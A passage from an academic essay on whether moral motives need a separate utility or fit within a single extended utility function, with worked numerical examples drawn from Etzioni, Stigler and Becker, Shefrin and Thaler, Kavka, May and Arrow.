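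Etzioni also cites experiments on helping. In one, Irving Piliavin and colleagues had a man collapse on New York subway trains in the late 1960s. Passengers helped him without prompting in 62 of 65 trials when he carried a cane, and in 19 of 38 when he seemed drunk. The passengers had no obvious gain from helping, which seems to favour Etzioni. But the experimenters thought that people helped mainly to relieve their own distress at seeing him, which is a form of pleasure-utility.

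He also cites Fellner and Marshall's 1968 study of twelve kidney donors. Relief from distress seems a less adequate explanation here, because donating a kidney is painful and risky. However, the donors often reported deciding almost immediately, which doesn't sound like balancing pleasure against duty. Such quick decisions also fit awkwardly with Etzioni's view, as Rowen and Dietrich explain it, that a decision is rational if a person reaches it by reasoning soundly from information she has collected, whatever her goal.

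Evidence of this sort can show that people don't act only for pleasure, but it can't rule out a single ranking. A kidney donor may rank saving someone's life above keeping both kidneys.

### How many utilities there are

If morality is a separate utility, there may be others. Etzioni accepts that theorists may need to recognise some of them. He argues that it is unfounded to worry that this will lead to "conceptual anarchy" and force everyone back to one overarching utility.

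Requiring a new utility to be irreducible keeps the list from growing without limit. Enjoying food and enjoying music are both forms of satisfaction, so neither needs a utility of its own. But someone torn between loyalty to her brother and fairness to strangers may find these as hard to reduce to each other as duty and pleasure, so by Etzioni's reasoning she might need three or more utilities.

A theorist who gives a person only two utilities still has to explain how a conflict between them leads to an action, as Isaac says any rival to the standard model must.

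### Balancing without a common scale

Etzioni argues that people balance pleasure against morality. Musialik and Musialik object that he never describes how. They agree with an earlier critic, Diane Swanson, that morality in his examples ends up constraining the pursuit of satisfaction. A person first rules out what would be wrong and then does whatever she likes best. She therefore maximises only one thing, which is not what Etzioni intended.

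Each extra dollar Smith gives increases his affirmation and reduces his pleasure, so the larger of any two gifts is better on one measure and worse on the other. If the measures are irreducible and we know nothing else about how he balances them, he might give any amount from nothing to his full budget of $1,000.

The theory does make a prediction if it includes a moral constraint. If Smith's religion requires him to give at least 10% of his income and he otherwise pleases himself, he gives $100. But he gives the same $100 after the flood, however badly the fund needs money. A fixed exchange rate between pleasure and affirmation would make his gift respond to the flood, but it would combine the two utilities into one.

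Musialik and Musialik think that one-level theories, which have no higher ranking to settle conflicts, either become single-utility theories or fail to explain choice. They find Gregory Kavka's suggestion that parts of a person play a game against each other more promising, as an approach that needs no common scale.

Musialik and Musialik's choice between a single scale and no explanation seems too strict. They point out in their 2017 paper that critics haven't proved that people can't choose between incommensurable values. The example of the graduate who could say only roughly how much money and interest mattered to her suggests a middle way.

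Suppose Smith is sure only that his own interests deserve a weight between 2.1 and 2.7, and this range doesn't change as he gives. He rejects a gift only if some other gift is better at every weight in the range. In an ordinary month he could then give anything from $100 to $300, and after the flood anything from $775 to $825. This prediction is testable, because a gift of $500 in either month would refute it. Yet he has no complete ranking of his options, so no single utility function represents his preferences. Etzioni might still object that a rough exchange rate makes pleasure and morality too comparable, but he would then need another explanation for why the flood makes Smith give more.

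## The defence of a single, extended utility function

Etzioni gave morality a utility of its own because he thought no single function could represent both pleasure and duty. Many economists would put both into one function, which Isaac calls an extended-utility representation. The modeller adds moral and social concerns to the list of things a person has preferences about, then treats them the same way as food or rent.

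### When Bonnie keeps a costly promise

Suppose Bonnie has promised to help a friend move house, but a rail strike means she will have to pay $x for a taxi. One simple extended utility function is

U = ln c + a × h + b × k

Here c is the money Bonnie has left for herself this month, h is the number of hours of work she saves her friend, and k is 1 if she keeps her promise and 0 if she doesn't. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as c grows, so an extra dollar matters less to her the more she has. a and b measure how much she cares about her friend's time and about keeping her promise.

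Let m be her money before the taxi fare. If she keeps the promise, her utility is ln(m − x) + ah + b. If she breaks it, her utility is ln m. She therefore keeps it whenever

x < m × (1 − e^−(ah + b))

Suppose she has $1,000, a is 0.02 and b is 0.06. The most she will pay depends on what is at stake:

| | ah + bk | Highest fare she will pay |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise, but helping saves two hours** | 0.04 | $39 |
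| **A promise, but her help saves no time** | 0.06 | $58 |
| **A promise, and helping saves two hours** | 0.10 | $95 |

With $2,000, Bonnie would pay twice as much in each case. The middle row matters most for the dispute with Sen, because there she gives up money to keep a promise that benefits nobody. The function represents this choice without implying that she enjoys it.

Bonnie weighs costs and benefits each time, so Isaac would call her behaviour weakly rule-governed. Behaviour is strongly rule-governed if a person follows a rule without considering whether the case might justify an exception. Isaac's examples include firms that set prices by a fixed markup and households with rigid budget categories. A utility function may fit such behaviour without describing how the firm or household decides.

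Rowen and Dietrich use a single function to model giving between two people, such as housemates. Suppose each has $1,000 and can give the other $200. In their model, someone who gives gets utility from her remaining money raised to one power, multiplied by her gift raised to another. Someone who keeps everything gets utility from her money alone. Measuring in hundreds of dollars, let the power on money be 1 and the power on the gift be 0.3:

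| | Her housemate gives | Her housemate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **She gives** | 10 × 2^0.3 = 12.3 | 8 × 2^0.3 = 9.8 |
| **She keeps** | 12 | 10 |

She gives if her housemate does and keeps her money otherwise. This is Sen's assurance ordering, which no fixed concern for Bill's gain could produce in the game with the caps. But she gives because her housemate's gift has made her richer, so that $200 is a smaller share of what she has, and not out of fairness. Rowen and Dietrich also consider a "grievance cost", which lowers the value of giving when the other person doesn't, and this comes closer to a sense of fairness.

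### Warm glow

In 1990 the economist James Andreoni added the act of giving to the utility function. People who give to a fund may care about its total size, but they may also get a "warm glow" from their own contribution.

A donor's response to a tax can distinguish these motives. Suppose she cares only about her own spending and the total amount a library receives. If the government taxes her $100 and gives it to the library, she should cut her gift by exactly $100, provided she was giving at least that much. This restores the combination of private spending and library funds she had before the tax, which is still the one she likes best.

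Now suppose her utility is 3 ln c + 2 ln F + ln g, where c is her own spending, F is the library's total and g is her own gift. Before the tax she gives $400, which leaves her $600 and brings the library's total to $800. After the tax she gives about $338, so the library ends up with $838. She cuts her gift by only $62 because paying the tax gives her no warm glow.

The term ln g could represent her pleasure or pride in giving, or her belief that everyone should do their part, which is close to what Margolis called participation. The name "warm glow" suggests a feeling, but the mathematics would be the same if she gave out of duty.

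### Stable tastes and changing prices

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When two people behave differently, economists should look for differences in the prices and incomes those people face, rather than end the inquiry by saying that they like different things. This is nearly the opposite of adding a new term to the utility function whenever someone does something unexpected, which is an easy way to fit behaviour.

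To make this plausible, they broadened the idea of a price. In their theory, people combine goods with time and skill to produce what they actually want, such as the appreciation of music. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, and either could earn $30 by working for that hour instead. A unit then costs the beginner $30 and the experienced listener $10, so the experienced listener will consume more of it even though the two have identical tastes.

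Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria from each dose. Suppose a dose used to give a user one unit of euphoria and now gives half a unit, so that euphoria costs her twice as much. If she responds by cutting her euphoria from ten units to eight, she needs 16 doses where she used to need ten, even though her taste for euphoria hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods relatively little, and the use of beneficially addictive ones, like music, relatively strongly.

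They explain habits in a similar way. Suppose a shopper buys one item per week and a thorough search for the best price costs her C in time and effort. If she stays with the same shop after a search, the price she pays rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, starting from p. With r purchases between searches, the average cost of each purchase is roughly

p × (1 + (r − 1)δ/2) + C/r

The shopper's average cost per purchase is lowest when she searches once every r = √(2C/δp) purchases, where C is the cost of a search, p is the item's price and δ is the proportion by which the price rises each time. If a search costs $10, the item costs $5 and the price rises by 1% each time, she should search once every 20 purchases. For the other 19 weekly purchases she seems to act out of habit, and she may ignore a better offer across the street.

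Stigler and Becker's account covers even fashion. People want social distinction, which depends partly on what others do. When others dress better, a person's standing falls unless she spends more on clothes. Stigler and Becker therefore expect fashion to get more attention in rich countries than in poor ones, even if tastes are the same in both.

These explanations are clever, but nobody can observe a listener's stock of musical skill any more than her taste for music. An economist who can assume whatever skills fit the data has as much freedom as one who can assume whatever tastes fit. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also claim that assuming differences in taste has never illuminated any significant behaviour, which seems too strong. If Bonnie keeps promises that her sister would break, when keeping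 them would be equally hard for both, the simplest explanation is that Bonnie cares more about keeping her word.

Dabbs (2021), in *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, avoids that explanation by treating virtue as a form of human capital, like musical skill, that people use to get other things. This might explain why a shopkeeper who relies on her reputation is honest. It seems less able to explain the middle row of Bonnie's table, where she pays $58 to keep a promise that helps nobody, unless she expects the habit to benefit her later.

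A single utility function doesn't require everyone to have the same tastes. Stigler and Becker's proposal that tastes are the same for everyone is useful to its defenders mainly because it discourages them from inventing a new taste to explain each new fact.

### Brennan and Lutz

Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, uses the term "single utility assumption" for the idea that a person can rank all her possible actions. He thinks choice is hard to make sense of without this assumption. He adds that economists need it to say whether a reform has made someone better off, since they have to compare her situation before and after.

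The graduate with two job offers is a counterexample to the first point, because she can choose the orchestra without ranking it above the law firm. Brennan's point about reforms is stronger, because if she moves from one job to the other, an economist can't say whether she has gained. But that may be the right conclusion, in which case a function that always gave an answer would sometimes give one that had no basis.

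Rowen and Dietrich draw two further objections from Brennan. The first is that people seem to weigh morality against their other interests, as when someone passes up a profit because she would feel worse about cheating. Theories that treat the two separately can't represent this trade-off. The second is that such theories have trouble saying which should take priority. Neither a person's reflection on a preference nor its service to society's wishes is a reliable reason to give it priority, because a murderer may have reflected carefully on his plan and a society may be racist.

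Mark Lutz replied to Brennan in *The Utility of Multiple Utility* (Lutz, 1993), and Brennan answered with *The Futility of Multiple Utility* (Brennan, 1993). Lutz, a humanistic economist, thought of a person as a dual self, with instrumental motives and a higher nature that respects people as ends in themselves. This suggests, in answer to Brennan's question about priority, that the higher nature should win. The murderer is a problem for this answer if "higher" means more reflective. If it means more moral, we need a moral theory to identify the higher self, and we still don't know when a real person will follow that self.

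Khalil (1997), in *Etzioni versus Becker*, traces part of the quarrel to two definitions of economics. One defines it as the study of a single kind of end, material welfare, which excludes moral ends and implies that they may be incommensurable with material ones. The other defines it as the study of optimisation, an aspect of all ends, including moral ones. Neither definition explains how people actually combine moral and material ends.

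White (2006), in *Multiple utilities and weakness of will*, takes a position between the two camps. He argues that one preference ranking, together with constraints, can describe a person who follows Kantian duties, and that multiple utilities are needed only to explain why people fail to do what they have judged appropriate. On this view, one ranking is enough if Bonnie stays in to babysit, but not if she decides that she ought to stay in and then goes out anyway.

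### Isaac's dilemma

Isaac's argument against multiple utilities is more general than Brennan's. A theory can't predict what people do when duty and pleasure conflict unless it specifies how they resolve the conflict. If they resolve it consistently, their choices fit a single ranking, which a single utility function can represent. Musialik and Musialik's objection to one-level theories has the same form.

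Isaac requires only what he calls formal commensurability, which means that an observer could afterwards represent the choices on one scale. The single function does not have to describe anyone's thoughts. Bonnie may not know how to compare a promise with a taxi fare in common units, but if she pays up to $58 and no more, and is just as consistent elsewhere, her choices are formally commensurable.

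Isaac responds to the complaint that a single function hides inner conflict. He grants that talk of several utilities draws more attention to conflict, but says that neither approach explains what happens in a hard decision. People also struggle to choose between a relaxing holiday and an exhilarating one, yet few would assign a separate utility to each. A modeller who thinks the struggle matters can describe it in words alongside either kind of theory.

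The dilemma assumes that people resolve their conflicts consistently. A theory can specify exactly how a person resolves them even if she does so inconsistently. Bonnie's rule of doing the most moral thing unless that lowered her welfare by more than four points always gave a definite answer, but its answers formed a cycle. A theory can also make predictions without resolving every conflict, as Smith's rough range of weights showed.

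Isaac accepts that the premise could be false. He says that whether conflicts between morality and self-interest produce inconsistent behaviour is an empirical question, and that if norms do make people behave inconsistently, something is wrong with extended utility. But he thinks this would not support multiple utilities until someone explains how they combine to produce the inconsistency. He would rather keep a single function and let the weights on its motives vary with circumstances. Theories in which parts of a person bargain with each other, or in which different situations trigger different rules, offer such an explanation by dropping the requirement that the result be consistent. The dilemma is therefore a good argument against Etzioni, who says that people balance pleasure and morality but doesn't explain how, but it is weak against anyone who specifies a definite rule.

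### Why my desires need not be selfish

Some critics object mainly to what a single utility function seems to imply about people's motives, rather than to the mathematics. If Bonnie helps her friend because doing so maximises her own utility, she seems to be helping for her own sake. Rowen and Dietrich accept this criticism of their own model. They say a single function can represent someone who does the right thing partly because she benefits from it, but not someone who does it simply because it is right.

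Isaac answers this worry with an argument from the English bishop Joseph Butler's sermons of 1726. All of Bonnie's desires are hers, but that doesn't make them all desires for her own benefit. Whether a desire is selfish depends on its object. If Bonnie wants her friend's move to go well, the object is the move. She may feel pleased when it goes well, but that is usually because she already wanted it to.

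The difference can affect what Bonnie chooses. Suppose that in one option her friend gets help but Bonnie never finds out, and in the other her friend gets no help but Bonnie believes her friend got it. Bonnie chooses the first if the h in her utility function is the number of hours her friend actually saves, and the second if h is the pleasure Bonnie gets from thinking about those hours. Either way she has a single utility function, but she is selfish only if h is her pleasure.

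Isaac quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who says that getting psychic rewards from helping others proves that we care directly about their welfare. "Proves" is too strong, since someone might enjoy helping because people thank her, and might stop if they didn't. But Butler's point holds even if some people help for selfish reasons, because it is only that "she did it for herself" doesn't follow from "she maximised her utility". I see no good reply to it as long as utility means a place in her ranking. Rowen and Dietrich reach their conclusion because they treat utility as partly a measure of well-being, so that whatever raises it must benefit the person.

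### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Their opponents say that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better outcomes. To "consequentialise" a duty not to do such acts is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts as the duty.

Suppose that if Bonnie broke her promise to babysit, two other sitters would keep promises they would otherwise break. If we rank outcomes only by the number of broken promises, the best outcome is the one in which she breaks hers. But we could rank an outcome in which Bonnie breaks a promise below one in which two other people break theirs. The best outcome is then the one in which she keeps her promise, as her duty requires.

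If this worked for every moral theory, consequentialism would exclude nothing. In a 2011 paper, *Consequentialize This*, the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that it doesn't. He broke consequentialism into three conditions and described moral theories that violate each of them:

- Everyone must use the same ranking. Bonnie's new ranking fails, because each of the other sitters would have to put their own broken promise at the bottom.
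- Every situation must contain at least one permissible act. A theory fails if it says that someone with two conflicting promises does wrong whatever she does.
- Verdicts in different situations must fit together as a single ranking requires. A theory fails if it tells Bonnie to follow her four-point rule, because its verdicts form a cycle.

The first condition is not a problem for economists, who give each person her own utility function anyway. The second matters only if the function is supposed to represent moral judgements. Someone who has made two conflicting promises still chooses an option, and a function can rank that option highest, but it can't express her belief that every option was wrong. The third condition applies fully to economics, because it is the consistency assumed in Isaac's dilemma. A theorist could avoid the cycle by adding what Bonnie turned down to the description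 of each outcome, but the theory would lose predictive power in the same way as with the cake slices.

A single utility function can also give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Minkler (1997) shows how this happens in economics in *The Problem with Utility*. Suppose a man gives his neighbour $50 of food every month. On one account, he strongly prefers that his neighbour have at least that much. On Minkler's account, he first checks whether he has a relevant commitment, fulfils it, and then spends the rest of his money to maximise his utility. On both accounts, he gives $50 and buys the same things for himself. But if he acts from commitment, he may get no satisfaction from his neighbour's meals, and may even resent them.

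Minkler adds that utility maximisers treat other people as instruments, but Butler's point answers this objection. His example is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to infer people's motives from their choices.

### Whether a function that fits everything explains anything

In *Altruism and morality*, Hodgson (2025) thinks the flexibility of utility functions is their main weakness. If someone in an experiment takes $4 when she could have had $5, an economist can say that she enjoys losing or likes to see others win. If a diner orders steak one day and fish the next, the economist can say that he may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson argues that because nobody can observe utility, no evidence could show that people aren't maximising it. Some economists have applied the same theory to rats and even bacteria, so Hodgson infers that it can't explain much about what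 is distinctive in human motives.

He objects that when economists derive successful predictions from the theory, the predictions come from the assumptions they add to it. He doesn't call the theory a tautology, because it could be false that people maximise anything, and he doesn't think that an unfalsifiable idea must be useless. He finds support in Herbert Gintis, who defends utility maximisation but wrote with Dirk Helbing that the rational choice model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences".

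Isaac agrees about the additional assumptions. He says that maximisation has no empirical content until an economist restricts what the function may contain, and he recommends using a few basic motives that each explain many kinds of behaviour. For example, people often tip in restaurants they will never visit again. An economist could explain this by a "taste for tipping", but that would predict nothing else, whereas a taste for fair exchange would also predict how the same people will behave when someone does them a service in other situations.

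Bonnie's function shows how a restriction can make a theory testable. It adds the value of helping to the value of keeping a promise, so the first two rows of her table determine the third. If an economist learns that Bonnie will pay up to $39 to save her friend two hours, and up to $58 to keep a promise that helps nobody, the function predicts that she will pay up to $95 when both reasons apply. If Bonnie pays $200, the function is wrong. The economist could then make it fit by adding a term for promises that help people. Hodgson's charge would be fair if the economist stopped there, but not if she used the new function to predict what Bonnie will do about a different promise and was willing to give it up if the prediction failed.

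So Hodgson is right about maximisation in general, but not about every theory that uses it. A specific function can fail a test, and if it passes many, we learn something about the person. What we learn depends on what the function's terms mean. If the economist has independent evidence that k stands for Bonnie's concern for her word, such as what she says or how she acts when nobody will find out, the function helps to explain why she took the taxi. Otherwise, it only summarises what she did.

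Hodgson's other objection is that utility maximisation misdescribes altruism. An altruist, in the ordinary sense, is willing to help others even if it leaves her worse off overall. A parent who dives into a freezing river after a child accepts a grave risk and isn't looking for a warm glow. Hodgson argues that a utility maximiser cannot be altruistic in this sense, because she never willingly accepts a loss of utility.

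If utility measures how well off the parent is, Hodgson is right, and economists who say that every gift benefits the giver have changed the meaning of altruism. But if utility only ranks options, the parent can rank saving the child highest and be much worse off for doing so. Hodgson also objects that the parent acts on a rush of emotion and the reasons come later. This is a better objection to the claim that a utility function explains the act, because if he is right, no stable ranking produced the dive.

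The representation claim is defensible, provided that people's choices are consistent when we describe their options the same way from one choice to the next. Moral motives alone don't rule out such a representation. The explanation claim holds only where there is separate evidence that the function's terms correspond to what moves the person. Extended utility doesn't support the normative claim, because showing that a function can include Bonnie's promises doesn't show that she would be irrational if no function could include them.

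## Several decision-makers within one person

One way to answer Isaac's dilemma is to treat a person as a small organisation whose members have different goals. Economists use such models mainly to study self-control, where the members disagree about whether to spend now or later, but the same methods apply to conflicts between duty and pleasure.

### A planner and her doers

Christmas clubs were savings accounts that locked a customer's money away until the holidays. For many years they paid no interest. Ordinary savings accounts paid interest and allowed withdrawals, so standard theory implies that nobody should have wanted a Christmas club. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, argued that customers wanted their money locked away. The paper appeared in a journal in 1981, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted its model among Thaler's main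 contributions when he won the economics prize.

Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people restrict their future choices because they know their tastes will change. Shefrin and Thaler thought this explanation was incomplete. Suppose that at 3 pm a man prefers fish for dinner, but by dinner time he always prefers meat. If he shops at 3 pm, knowing that his tastes will change isn't enough for him to decide which to buy. By contrast, a man who always orders too much when he is hungry thinks his earlier, calmer preference is the right one. Shefrin and Thaler added a planner to represent that judgement.

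In their model, a separate doer controls spending in each period t. The doer cares only about its own satisfaction, Zₜ(cₜ), which rises with the amount it spends, cₜ. The planner spends nothing and has a utility function V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T) that covers every doer's satisfaction. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything at once. The planner can restrain it in two ways:

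- Rules change what the doer is able to do. Examples are a locked account and a ban on borrowing.
- Guilt, measured by a number θ, changes what the doer wants to do. It makes each extra dollar of spending less satisfying, until the doer prefers to stop.

Suppose a worker has $500 to last two weeks. Each doer's satisfaction is √c − θc, where c is the amount it spends and θ is the strength of its guilt, and V is the sum of the two satisfactions. Only the first doer needs restraint, because the second can safely spend whatever is left. With enough guilt, the first doer stops spending at c = 1/(4θ²).

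| | First week | Second week | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No restraint** | $500 | $0 | 22.4 |
| **Guilt (θ = 0.05)** | $100 | $400 | 25.0 |
| **A rule that splits the money equally** | $250 | $250 | 31.6 |

This is the best level of guilt, but it halves the first doer's satisfaction from its $100. A little guilt is worse than none. If θ is 0.02, the first doer still spends all $500 but enjoys it less, so V falls to 12.4. The worker would pay up to $187 to have the rule instead of guilt, which is much more than the interest lost by using an account that pays none.

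Rules also have drawbacks. Someone else may have to enforce them, and it is hard to list in advance every emergency that should count as an exception. Shefrin and Thaler therefore expect people to mix rules and incentives, as firms do with employees. They mention college basketball players who asked for a $10,000 graduation bonus in their professional contracts. They also suggest that a personal rule against borrowing explains why many students refuse subsidised loans at 3%, even though they could make a certain gain by putting the money in a savings account. These are everyday examples, not tests of the model, and some students may have refused the loans because they disliked paperwork.

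Musialik and Musialik report Etzioni's objection that this is still a single-utility theory, with the planner now holding the one utility. He is right if we describe the worker's options in full, including her guilt, because she then always does what maximises V. But no function of her spending alone can represent her choices, because she spends $100 and $400 without the club and $250 twice with it, although she could afford both plans in each case.

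### What self-control costs

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the cost of restraint more precise. Their model has one long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. The two agree about how enjoyable each action is today, but the short-run self ignores the future. Each period works as follows:

1. The long-run self chooses how much self-control to use. This changes the short-run self's preferences, at a cost to both selves.
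2. The short-run self takes the action it now likes best.

The long-run self can therefore get any action it wants by paying for the cheapest self-control that makes the short-run self choose it. Call this cost C(a) for an action a, and let u(a) be today's enjoyment without self-control. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the selves has the same solutions as one person's problem of maximising

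Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)]

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next period relative to this one. In the simplest version, C is a number γ times the difference in enjoyment between the most tempting action available and the one taken. If enjoyment is the logarithm of spending and there is no other income, the person saves a share δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)) of her wealth each period. With δ = 0.9, she spends 10% of her wealth if self-control takes no effort (γ = 0) and about 18% if γ is 1.

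When the cost is proportional to the gap, adding a temptation to the menu lowers the value of every other option by the same amount, so it doesn't change how they rank. This is no longer true if the cost is convex, meaning that each extra bit of restraint costs more than the last. Suppose fruit, a biscuit and cake give a diner 1, 2 and 4 units of enjoyment today. Counting her later health as well, they are worth 10, 7 and 0 before any cost of self-control. The table subtracts either the gap in enjoyment or its square:

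| Menu | Cost equal to the gap | Cost equal to the gap squared |
|---|---|---|
| **Fruit, biscuit** | Fruit 9, biscuit 7 | Fruit 9, biscuit 7 |
| **Fruit, biscuit, cake** | Fruit 7, biscuit 5, cake 0 | Fruit 1, biscuit 3, cake 0 |

With the squared cost, she switches from fruit to the biscuit when cake is added, although she doesn't take the cake. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, another name for the condition the cake eater broke, so no utility function over the desserts alone can represent her choices. She still maximises a single function, but it must also depend on the most tempting item on the menu.

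With the proportional cost, a single function over desserts can represent the diner's choices, since she always chooses fruit over the biscuit and the biscuit over cake. But she would also pay to have the cake taken away, because her best option is worth 7 when cake is available and 9 when it isn't. To represent this, the function has to rank menus as well as desserts.

Fudenberg and Levine argue for a convex cost of self-control from experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when they had more on their minds. This suggests that self-control is a limited resource, but it is only indirect evidence about the shape of the cost.

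They also use the model to explain a puzzle about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin described in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at any lifetime wealth below $350,000. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, then at $340,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which hardly anyone would do.

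In Fudenberg and Levine's version, the person decides at the bank how much cash to carry to a nightclub. She judges a small bet at the club against the cash in her pocket. With $300 and logarithmic utility, she refuses the first bet, because 200 × 405 is less than 300 × 300. She judges the large bet against her savings and accepts it. A single function of lifetime wealth can't produce both answers. The explanation depends on people treating pocket cash as money to spend now, and Fudenberg and Levine admit that the psychology of money is not well understood.

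### A prisoner's dilemma inside one person

The long-run self and the planner each have a function that takes account of everyone else's satisfaction. The philosopher Gregory Kavka did without such a function in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991), which compares individual choices with those of groups. As Musialik and Musialik describe his proposal, a person contains several subagents, each of which ranks the options by one value. Her actions depend on these rankings and on the rules of the game the subagents play.

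A novelist with two small children might have one part that cares only about how many pages she writes each day and another that cares only about how many hours of full attention the children get. The writing part decides whether she works on the book in the evening, and the parenting part decides whether she interrupts her working day to check on the children.

| | No interruptions | Interruptions |
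|---|---|---|
| **No evening work** | 6 pages, 3 hours | 3 pages, 4 hours |
| **Evening work** | 7 pages, 1 hour | 4 pages, 2 hours |

Evening work adds a page whatever the parenting part does, and interruptions add an hour whatever the writing part does. So she works in the evening, interrupts her day, and ends up with four pages and two hours. Both parts would prefer six pages and three hours. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and we can work out its result without knowing how many pages an hour with the children is worth. Kavka's approach therefore produces a choice between values with no common unit, which Etzioni's "balancing" did not.

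Any utility function that rises with both pages and hours ranks six pages and three hours above four pages and two hours, so it can't produce her choice. Even a strange function that ranked less of both higher would fail if she faced a different choice. Suppose a shared office offers a strict timetable that rules out both evening work and interruptions, which would give her six pages and three hours. Her only alternative is to carry on as she is, with four pages and two hours. Both parts favour the timetable, so she signs up. She therefore picks six pages and three hours when these are the only two outcomes, but ends up with four pages and two hours when all four are possible.

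It is less clear that anyone is ever in this position. Moreh (1993), in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, questioned the idea, and Kavka (1993), in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*, defended it. One difficulty is that the novelist's parts share a memory and face the same choice every day, so the writing part could leave the evenings alone for as long as the parenting part leaves the working day alone. If the novelist can decide on her whole timetable at once, she also has something like a planner, who would choose six pages and three hours. An internal dilemma seems most likely when different motives take over at different times of day and she hasn't noticed the pattern.

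Roberts (2018), in *The prisoners may be in two minds*, put two parts inside each player of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the game with the caps, Rose and Bill each have a mercenary part and an altruistic part. The altruistic part also likes to gain, but feels guilty if it is the one that defects. Roberts assumes that a person cooperates only if both parts do, and finds four stable outcomes. In each, exactly one part of each person defects, so both people keep their caps and are in internal conflict.

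For the two people, this is the same result as in the ordinary game, and a single selfish utility function for each would produce it. The result also depends heavily on Roberts's rule. If one cooperative part were enough to make a person cooperate, there would also be a stable outcome in which both give their caps away. Roberts gives no evidence for either rule.

Musialik and Musialik make a similar complaint about Kavka, that a theory of consumer choice can't rest on payoffs invented for the purpose. They suggest deriving the payoffs from each part's preferences over everything the person consumes, whichever part buys it.

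Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, analyse a model of this kind, in which an "Ego" divides a person's money between an impulsive self called Hot and a calmer one called Cold, who then shop separately. If the person has $100, Hot might want to spend $70 on treats and the rest on ordinary goods, while Cold wants to spend only $40 on treats. If Ego gives their utilities equal weight and both goods cost the same, it gives Hot about $55 and Cold about $45. Hot buys only treats, because Cold is already buying more ordinary goods than Hot wants. Cold buys only ordinary goods, because Hot is already buying more treats than Cold wants. Neither gets the overall mix it wants, and each buys a more extreme mix than it would if it controlled all the money.

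Yet a single utility function, defined over the person's total purchases, reproduces what she buys in this example. She buys $55 of treats and $45 of other goods, which is what she would buy if she maximised the average of the two utilities. No one could tell from a shop's records that two selves had done the buying.

### The person as a committee

The parts of a person might also vote. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge options by several criteria will often have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe his experiment. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

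| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| **B** | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| **C** | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Suppose a student compares three candidates by giving one vote each to intelligence, looks and wealth. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Each criterion gives a consistent ranking, but the majority vote produces a cycle in which no candidate beats both of the others.

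Seventeen of the 62 students made circular choices, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for each pair would also have produced about 15 circles, but they would have run in both directions. The chance that 17 random circles all run the same way is about 1 in 65,000, so the students were responding to the criteria somehow.

The students may have picked one criterion at random for each pair and followed it, rather than counting votes. Such a student would prefer A to B two times in three, and likewise B to C and C to A. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 18 circles in the direction May found and two in the other. That is close to his result, although each student has a consistent ranking at any given moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue more generally that there is no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences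 in individuals. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) warn that random procedures can also produce mostly transitive choices, so a lack of circles doesn't prove that people have stable preferences.

The other 45 students made transitive choices, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence. The random procedure would have produced only about nine such rankings, so some students probably put intelligence first. A utility function could represent each of the 45 students' answers. May's conclusion that utility theory fails "even to an approximation" in many economic situations therefore goes well beyond what this experiment shows. The experiment was also informal, and its choices were hypothetical.

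Requiring a larger majority doesn't remove the problem. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who prefers one option to another if it is better on at least 11 of 12 criteria. With 12 options, this person's preferences can still form a circle. This happens if the options are numbered from 1 to 12 and each criterion ranks them in that order but starts from a different number, returning to 1 after 12. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every criterion except the one that starts from 2. In the same way, 2 beats 3, and so on up to 12, which beats 1.

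They suggest that in such cases a person's choices may be circular even though her preferences are not. Counting criteria is an easy way to approximate a ranking that would take more effort to work out, and it may go wrong only when the options are nearly equally good. They admit that this is hard to verify, since they cannot find out someone's preferences independently of her choices.

### What Arrow's theorem implies about one person

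Majority voting is only one way to combine criteria. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that every way of combining rankings has some drawback. If there are at least three options, no method turns every possible set of rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If every voter prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y, and not on any third option.
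- No single voter's preferences always decide.

Arrow was thinking of people, but the proof is the same if the voters are one person's criteria. May's students illustrate some of the ways to avoid the impossibility. Those who always put intelligence first violated the last condition, and those who chose whichever option won on more criteria gave up transitivity.

A student could also award 3 points for first place on each criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third. Each candidate gets 6 points, so she is indifferent between them and has a preference ordering. But if C drops out and she awards 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 5 points and B gets 4. Her ranking of A and B depends on C, which breaks the second condition.

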